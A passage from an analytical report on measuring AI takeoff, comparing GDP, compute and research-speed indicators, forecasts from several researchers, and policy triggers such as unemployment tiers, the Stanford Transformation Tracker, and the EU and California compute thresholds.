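Task coverage gives a fourth answer. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year 1 and reaches 100% at the end of year 5. By Davidson's measure the takeoff lasts five years, somewhat longer than his three-year median. Bostrom would call a takeoff of that length moderate. When AI reaches 100%, GDP is only 50% higher than it was at the start.

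A small correction to the data can change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow by the GDP measure. Suppose statisticians later decide that output in year 5 was 10% higher than they first reported, perhaps because they had missed some of the companies' investment in reorganizing their work. Growth in year 5 rises from 20% to 32%, and growth in year 6 falls from 110% to 91%, so output no longer doubles in year 6. If it doubles in year 7 instead, the four years to check are years 3 to 6, when output grew 2.9-fold. The takeoff would then be reclassified from fast to slow, although nothing about the AI has changed.

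Capital's takeoff can change from slow to fast under a different rule. Davidson compares each doubling time with the next, and calls a ratio of 4 or more fast. Counting back from the end of year 6, the stock of machines took one year to double, two years for the doubling before that, and about 21 years for the one before that, assuming earlier growth of 3% a year. The ratios are about 11 and then 2. The first ratio makes capital's takeoff fast too, because growth went from ordinary to explosive with hardly anything in between. The takeoff still counts as slow under Christiano's rule, because two years of rapid growth are enough to complete a four-year doubling.

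No verdict that depends on a one-year doubling would be available before year 6. If the point of no return came at the start of year 4, output would have grown by about 14% over the previous three years, and people would still be arguing about whether takeoff had begun.

### Quantities that already double within a year

Christiano's rule works for world output because output normally takes more than 20 years to double. AI compute doubles about every nine months, so its first one-year doubling has already happened. The rule depends only on growth before that doubling, so applying it to compute gives the same result whether AI transforms the world in 2027 or stalls.

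AI company revenue has the same problem. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's revenue doubles about every three and a half months. Effective compute, at the rough 50-fold yearly growth calculated earlier, doubles about every two months. Things that are new and small often grow this fast, so a one-year doubling doesn't show that they are about to change the world.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centers has not yet doubled within a year, but the result under the rule is nearly settled for this measure too. Use grew 50% in 2025. Another year at that pace would bring it to 2.25 times its level at the start of 2025, so it would have doubled well within the rule's four years. Any later one-year doubling would then count as part of a slow takeoff. For the world's total electricity use, which grows about 3% a year, either result is still possible. Choosing to measure AI's own electricity use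 therefore almost guarantees the answer "slow".

It makes more sense to compare growth in quantities like these with its recent trend, as METR did for progress at Anthropic. But there is no agreed figure for how large a change makes a takeoff fast.

### What forecasters were predicting in late 2026

METR's report led many forecasters to revise their timelines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Most of the best-known forecasts are now about what AI will be able to do and include little about output.

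| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
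| Kokotajlo | The same as Erdil | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | The pace of change in society | human and organizational change sets the pace |

The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that companies don't deliberately slow down.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will be able to replace the best researchers. They extrapolate trends in AI's judgment about research, in how much AI speeds up employees and in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated. They also run their own model of AI progress and keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and none of them uses GDP. The closest the group has come to an economic measure is AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers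 using it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, but the group prefers to use coding uplift.

Whether new evidence changes a takeoff forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster measures. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. METR's report implied that it was. This was a large surprise for anyone tracking the speed of research, and it was a major reason the group moved its dates forward. Someone who judged takeoff by world output would have had no reason to change their forecast.

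The *AI 2027* scenario has a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last about a year and a half and end in mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further unless automation made up for that. Their estimate of the takeoff's length doesn't require a prediction about economic output. In the terms Christiano and Barnett use, the same events could count as a slow takeoff, a fast one or none at all, depending on how soon the economy responded.

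#### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth, discussed their forecasts in November. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap reflects partly a disagreement about AI and partly a difference in the events they are forecasting. AI could surpass every expert at mental work long before robots take over kitchens and building sites.

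*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also reports how likely Erdil and Kokotajlo think it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says about 20% and Kokotajlo says over 50%. This disagreement is about facts, and it is smaller than the dates suggest. Evidence four times as likely if the world is heading for an explosion as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20% (odds of one to four) to 50% (odds of one to one). Both men accept that the difference is not huge and that society needs a plan either way.

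Erdil traces most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the software-only singularity, a takeoff driven by better software on a fixed supply of chips. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that this could produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then more likely than not accelerate a great deal. GDP data could not settle this disagreement for years, because neither is making a claim about next year's output.

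Patel has moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. These forecasts also concern ability. In his interview with Christiano, Patel asked why AI revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that the pace of progress had doubled. Measuring takeoff by revenue would have led people to the opposite conclusion about that autumn from measuring it by research progress.

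#### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

The dispute with the "AI as normal technology" camp is more about what people are forecasting. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organizations can change than on how fast AI improves.

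Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose it takes four years to find a new drug and eight years to test it. If AI finds the drug in a week, that step becomes about 200 times as fast, but the drug reaches patients only a third sooner, after eight years instead of twelve. (Companies could run more trials at once, so the number of new drugs might rise by more than this.) This takeoff would look very fast to someone measuring AI's ability and slow to someone measuring its benefits to patients. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether better institutions or computer simulations could shorten the tests.

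Some of the disagreement is factual, however. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's evidence comes mostly from tests with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether AI can do open-ended work. But the rejections don't refute METR, since AI could speed up research a lot by doing the checkable parts while people choose the questions. The two sides would learn more from AI's later attempts at open-ended research than from any economic statistic.

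They also disagree about how very capable AI would affect the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues criticize the view that superintelligence would sweep away slow regulators and organizations. They attribute this view to many AI executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already tried to explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. One reason is that forecasts of different quantities can't be averaged. The midpoint between superintelligence in 2027 and full automation in 2040 is around 2033, which isn't anyone's forecast for either event.

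GDP is especially unhelpful in this dispute. Yudkowsky expected rules and institutions to keep world output on its usual path until the day AI killed everyone. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and regard existing institutions as a source of stability. Several more years of ordinary growth would fit both views, so they would not be evidence for one over the other.

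## Monitoring indicators and setting policy triggers

Governments have to make policy on AI before anyone knows whose forecast is right. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. One response is to pass a law now that takes effect only if an indicator crosses a set threshold, called the trigger.

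### What a trigger needs

A policy trigger has to be observable early enough for the policy to help people prepare. A law that took effect only after output had doubled within a year would come too late to do that.

A trigger should also be hard to game. If new duties apply above 10²⁶ training operations, a company could avoid them by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵, which gives up only 1% of the compute.

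Revisions are a bigger problem for a law than for a forecast. Suppose a law pays everyone $10,000 a year once economic growth passes 6%. Statisticians first report growth of 6.1%, then revise it to 5.9%. The government must either stop payments people have begun to rely on or continue payments that were triggered by an error.

The indicator that triggers a policy should also be closely related to the harm the policy addresses. Income support should depend on jobs or pay. Safety inspections, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus, should depend on what AI systems can do, not on unemployment.

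California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, contains a similar list. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the officials who review the law's scope to consider whether developers can tell in advance that it will apply to them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favor inputs such as compute, because a company can plan its compute but nobody knows beforehand how a model will affect employment.

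### Trammell's case for agreeing in advance

In a slow-moving world, legislators can respond to economic events as they happen. Trammell argues that this will stop working if AI speeds up the rest of the world more than it speeds up lawmaking. Responses will then be timely only if lawmakers have already agreed on what to do in each case.

Conditional policies may also be easier to agree on. Some people want a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, because they expect AI to push wages down. Others object that wages haven't fallen yet. Both groups might accept a UBI that starts to grow only when the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers) passes 80%. Trammell sees room for the same compromise on safety rules. Someone who doubts that AI will soon be very powerful loses little by accepting rules that apply only if AI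 reaches that point.

He thinks a well-chosen economic index might reflect AI's social and geopolitical consequences better than a threshold based on features of a model, and that a badly chosen one might not. The 80% figure was only his illustration, but it shows how hard the choice is. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the US capital share was 42% in 2023. Out of every $100 of income, workers therefore received $58. The capital share can get to 80% in two very different ways:

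- Total pay stays at $58 while income grows to $290. Workers are on average as well off as before. At 30% growth a year this takes about four years.
- Income stays at $100 while total pay falls to $20. Workers lose two thirds of what they earned.

The UBI would start at the same point in both cases, though workers need it far more in the second. Pay could even halve, to $29, without triggering the UBI, because the capital share would be only 71%. A trigger based on pay would better protect workers' living standards, but the capital share is a better guide to how much income there is to tax.

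Revisions cause less trouble when a policy starts gradually, as in Trammell's example. If the UBI rose by $1,000 a year for each percentage point above 80%, a revision of half a point would change the payment by $500 a year instead of switching a large program on or off.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Several indicators together might give a more reliable warning than one. William Nordhaus, the economist who traced the price of light, proposed six in a 2021 paper that asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity". He meant a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise faster and faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists his six signs:

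- Capital can readily replace labor (an elasticity of substitution above one).
- Productivity growth is rising.
- The capital share is rising.
- Capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth is escaping the standard accounts.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near.

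The lab monitors the second, third and fifth signs. It leaves out the first because economists have no timely and consistent estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, and the last because nobody regularly publishes figures on growth that the accounts miss. It plans to fill that gap with its GDP-B surveys of free goods.

Capital per unit of output could rise early in a takeoff and fall later, so legislators couldn't write a threshold for it. Researchers could still learn something from both movements.

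### The Transformation Tracker

The lab's Transformation Tracker follows 12 economic series and updates its verdicts every month. These were the readings on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain) | Neutral |
| Growth in output per hour worked | Neutral |
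| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Capital share of electronics, including suppliers | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any sector | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of companies' fixed assets | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral |
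| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The two shares that include suppliers are a test for machines that make machines. Suppose a device sells for $100, and its maker pays $40 to suppliers, $24 to its own workers and $36 to its owners. If the suppliers' $40 is eventually split evenly between workers and owners, capital's share of the price is 56% ($36 + $20). If that share reached 100%, nobody in the supply chain would be working for pay, and the machines would be reproducing themselves. This could happen in electronics long before it showed in the capital share of the whole economy.

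To decide whether a reading is unusual, the lab simulates what each series might have done if nothing had changed. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from it typically last. It then generates an artificial history from those estimates, fits the same model to that history and simulates the years after 2019. Repeating this many times gives a range of outcomes. Refitting the model each time widens the range to account for error in the estimated trend.

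The lab compares the average of the past year's real data with this range. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence for transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th counts as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and anything else is neutral.

After 2019, the simulations hold each series near its 2010 level instead of continuing the old trend, and this greatly affects the verdicts. Suppose a share of income has risen 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 and stood at 35% in 2010. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach 39.8% in 2026. If the 95th percentile of the no-change range is 39%, the tracker will report strong evidence of transformation even though the trend hasn't changed.

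July's two strong readings, for the capital share and the share of software and research, both reflect continuing historical upward trends, according to the lab's notes. The lab deliberately counts the persistence of such trends as evidence, and a slow automation of the economy could well have begun before 2010. But a strong reading doesn't mean that anything changed when chatbots arrived. Overall, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

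Even if nothing had changed, chance would put about a fifth of the readings, or two to three of the 12, at or above the 80th percentile. The tracker had six positive readings, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. But the series overlap, so these are not six independent pieces of evidence.

### Why interest rates might move first

Most of the tracker's series can move only after AI has changed production. Interest rates can move as soon as investors expect the change. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Companies will also pay more to borrow if new machines earn more. The standard formula for the first effect is:

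real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth of consumption

Here ρ is again the discount rate, and θ is how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If investors were certain of 2% growth for five years and 30% for the next five, average growth would be 16% and the ten-year rate would be 17%.

Investors are never certain, and doubt weakens the signal more than one might think. If they gave that boom a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth throughout, the ten-year rate would be only about 3.8%. At a 50% chance, it would be 7.7%. A bond pays the same sum in both futures, but the money is worth much less to people who have become rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the ordinary future.

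A 0.8-point rise in interest rates could easily have another cause, such as government borrowing. It also doesn't show what kind of future investors expect, since people have little reason to save whether they expect to be much richer or think they may soon be dead. Interest rates are available every day and aren't revised, so they make a good early warning, but they are a poor trigger for most policies because they depend on what investors believe.

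The tracker measures interest rates by the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. An earlier version, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab called the Takeoff Tracker, rated interest rates neutral. By July the rating had changed to mild, though the lab still described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. A small change in the yield can change the rating if it crosses a percentile threshold.

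### When the indicators disagree

Averaging the 12 readings would hide disagreements between the series, which can be informative. Growth in computers, software and electricity use alongside ordinary productivity growth could mean that an AI boom is in its early stages and companies haven't yet learned to use the equipment, or that they are wasting their money. A rising capital share with ordinary output growth means that owners are gaining on workers, possibly because companies face less competition. If output took off while the capital share stayed flat, automation would be an unlikely cause.

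A law that used many series would need a rule for combining them. If the 12 series were independent and nothing had changed, a policy triggered by a strong reading in any one of them would have a 46% chance of starting by accident. Requiring three strong readings at once would cut that chance to 2%, but the policy would start later in a real takeoff. Because the series overlap, the exact odds would differ, but the tradeoff would remain.

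The tracker also lags by design, because the lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading indicators, which are more speculative. In July 2026, its readings for output and productivity growth were still neutral, nine months after METR saw AI progress at Anthropic speed up.

### Unemployment as a trigger

Anthropic has proposed US economic policies for three levels of disruption, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The framework by Anthropic (2026), published in June, sets them out as follows:

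| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, insurance against lower wages, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used it up, rules on how fast companies displace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly a basic income and new taxes |

Anthropic chose unemployment as an indicator because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that much of society isn't sharing in the gains.

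The top tier has no numerical threshold. A legislator would have to choose between the highest monthly US unemployment rate since 1948, which was 14.8% in April 2020, and the estimates of around 25% for 1933. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that tier.

The investment accounts are in the lowest tier because policies that take years to work have to start before any disruption is visible, without waiting for a trigger. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to only $1,145 in two years but to $3,870 in twenty.

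The unemployment rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose five people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed and AI displaces ten more. The rate rises to 15% if all ten look for work, but only to 5.6% (5 out of 90) if they all give up, which leaves the economy in the lowest tier. Anthropic recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but gives no thresholds for them.

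Even a clear rise in unemployment may be hard to attribute to AI. OpenAI reports that since early 2024 unemployment has risen more in some occupations with little exposure to AI than in others that are more exposed. It expects AI to change people's tasks before it eliminates whole occupations.

An unemployment trigger suits a takeoff in which AI quickly replaces office workers who then look for new jobs. It would respond late if companies stopped hiring before they laid people off, and it might not respond at all if people kept their jobs at much lower pay. It would also miss a takeoff confined to AI research, because a few thousand people could lose their jobs without changing the national rate.

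#### Extended Benefits

The United States already has an unemployment trigger. Congress created the Extended Benefits program in 1970 to lengthen unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic's framework notes that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to supplement it with emergency extensions.

The program's rules help explain this. The main trigger requires the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits to average at least 5% over 13 weeks and to be at least 20% higher than the average for the same weeks of the previous two years. Suppose the rate jumps from 3% to 8% and stays there. A year later, it is still 45% above the average of the previous two years, so the extra benefits continue. After two years, it is no longer above that average, so the extra benefits stop even though the rate hasn't fallen. The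 rate also falls when people run out of regular benefits, including those still out of work. States can adopt additional triggers, which is one reason support differs from state to state.

That design is reasonable for recessions because they end. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, support would end just as people learned that their jobs weren't coming back. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. Even with a better trigger, extensions would still depend on many states' old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic.

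#### OpenAI's automatic safety nets

OpenAI made a similar proposal in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* recommends cash, training and wage insurance that automatically expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", but gives no numbers for the thresholds and doesn't name a statistic to measure disruption. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory.

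The term "AI-driven" could cause trouble because someone would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to the proposal's focus on displacement in specific industries. It compares this focus to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and considers that program's eligibility rules too restrictive. The institute wants support for all unemployed workers, whatever the cause.

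Thresholds for each industry would also miss a takeoff that caused small job losses across many industries. If every industry lost 3% of its jobs, nearly five million Americans would be out of work, but no industry would reach a threshold of, say, 10%.

### Compute thresholds in law

The compute thresholds already in force are much more definite. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The current text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

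Developers have to notify the EU within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They should know well in advance that they will meet it, because they have to set aside the compute before training a large model. They can also argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

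California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. SB 53 applies once a developer starts training a model it intends to take past that level. The heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

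A compute threshold triggers early and is fairly hard to dispute, but it goes out of date. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025 used 50 times the EU's threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated July 27, 2026, although the law requires the Commission to update it when necessary.

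California made it harder to update its definition of which developers the law covers. An earlier draft let the attorney general do so by regulation, but according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. This protects developers from sudden changes, but the definition can stay out of date until the legislature acts. The EU's experience suggests that giving an agency the power to update a definition isn't enough by itself to keep it current.

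If a compute threshold isn't updated, it covers more and more ordinary models. Better software, however, lets dangerous models fall below the threshold. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, matching a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in two years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the same reduction will take nearly seven years. A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a small model to imitate a larger one. California's definition counts the compute used for a model's original training and later changes, but doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate model it learned from.

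The laws would therefore work best in a takeoff that required ever larger training runs and worst in one driven by software. The EU could still designate an efficient model, but only if officials found out what it could do. California's revenue test could also miss a well-funded company that kept its best AI to itself, like the secretive project in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, because it might have no revenue. Without revenue, the company would still count as a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework.

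### Company thresholds for faster research

A takeoff driven by software should show up first in the speed of AI research, and some companies have set thresholds for that speed. Anthropic's threshold is research moving twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. A doubling is well within the estimate's margin of error, and the result depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline. People could therefore disagree in good faith, using the same data, about whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

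METR's study also took 11 weeks and required Anthropic's internal data. If software were improving eight times as fast as before, a company would make as much progress in those 11 weeks as it previously made in about 20 months. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At the same speed, a company would make two years' worth of progress between summaries.

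Company thresholds are easier to change than legal ones. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's yearly review covers which models and developers fall under the law, not how fast AI research is progressing. Ziosi lists AI that fully automates its own development among the challenges California has yet to address.

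These thresholds could detect a takeoff a year or more before any economic indicator did. They would not detect one at a company without such a threshold, and they provide little information about job losses.

### A GDP trigger and a compute trigger, by date

A hypothetical case shows how far apart two triggers can be. A company in California starts a 100-day training run on January 10, 2028. The run will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 3 × 10²⁴ a day. The EU and California still have their present compute thresholds, and an imaginary US law starts emergency payments when real GDP is more than 6% higher than a year earlier.

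The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, follows it with two updates, and usually makes larger revisions in September. Suppose the economy grows at an annual rate of 2.4% in each of the first two quarters of 2028, then at 4%, 8%, 12% and 16% in the next four as companies start to use the new AI. The agency first estimates growth in the 12% quarter at 9% and doesn't correct it until September.

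| Date | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2028 | Training starts | California's law covers the model |
| January 13, 2028 | The run passes 10²⁵ operations | The EU must receive notice by January 27 |
| April 19, 2028 | Training ends | |
| July 2028 | Economic growth begins to rise | |
| Late January 2029 | First estimate for October–December | GDP up 4.2% in a year, no payments |
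| Late April 2029 | First estimate for January–March | GDP up 5.8%, no payments |
| Late July 2029 | First estimate for April–June | GDP up 9.2%, payments start |
| Late September 2029 | Annual revision | The April figure should have been 6.5% |

The compute trigger fires more than 18 months before the GDP trigger. The first payment comes about a year after growth rises. Publication accounts for one month of that delay and the faulty estimate for three. Most of the rest arises because the law compares GDP with its level a year earlier. If the law used a single quarter's growth, payments would start in January 2029, when the agency reports 8%. But quarterly growth is erratic. The US economy grew at an annual rate of about 7% in the third quarter of 2003, for reasons unrelated to AI.

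Even the yearly comparison would have given a false alarm in 2021. US GDP in the second quarter of that year was about 12% higher than a year earlier because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Erdil and Besiroglu's rule would have prevented the false alarm because it compares output with its earlier peak.

The compute trigger has many more false alarms because it fires for every training run of this size, including those that produce unremarkable models. False alarms are tolerable when the trigger only leads to a notice or a published report, but a government couldn't start nationwide payments every time a company trained a large model. The early warning helps only if officials use the time. In this example, the EU has 12 weeks between the notice and the end of training to prepare its tests.

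GDP might also fall as AI automates work. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* describes a model with no automation at first, then a period of partial automation in which GDP falls, and finally full automation in which it rises. The model is highly stylized and isn't meant to predict real figures. But if something like it happened, a law triggered by fast growth would not take effect while AI was replacing workers, and tax revenue would be falling when people most needed the law's payments.
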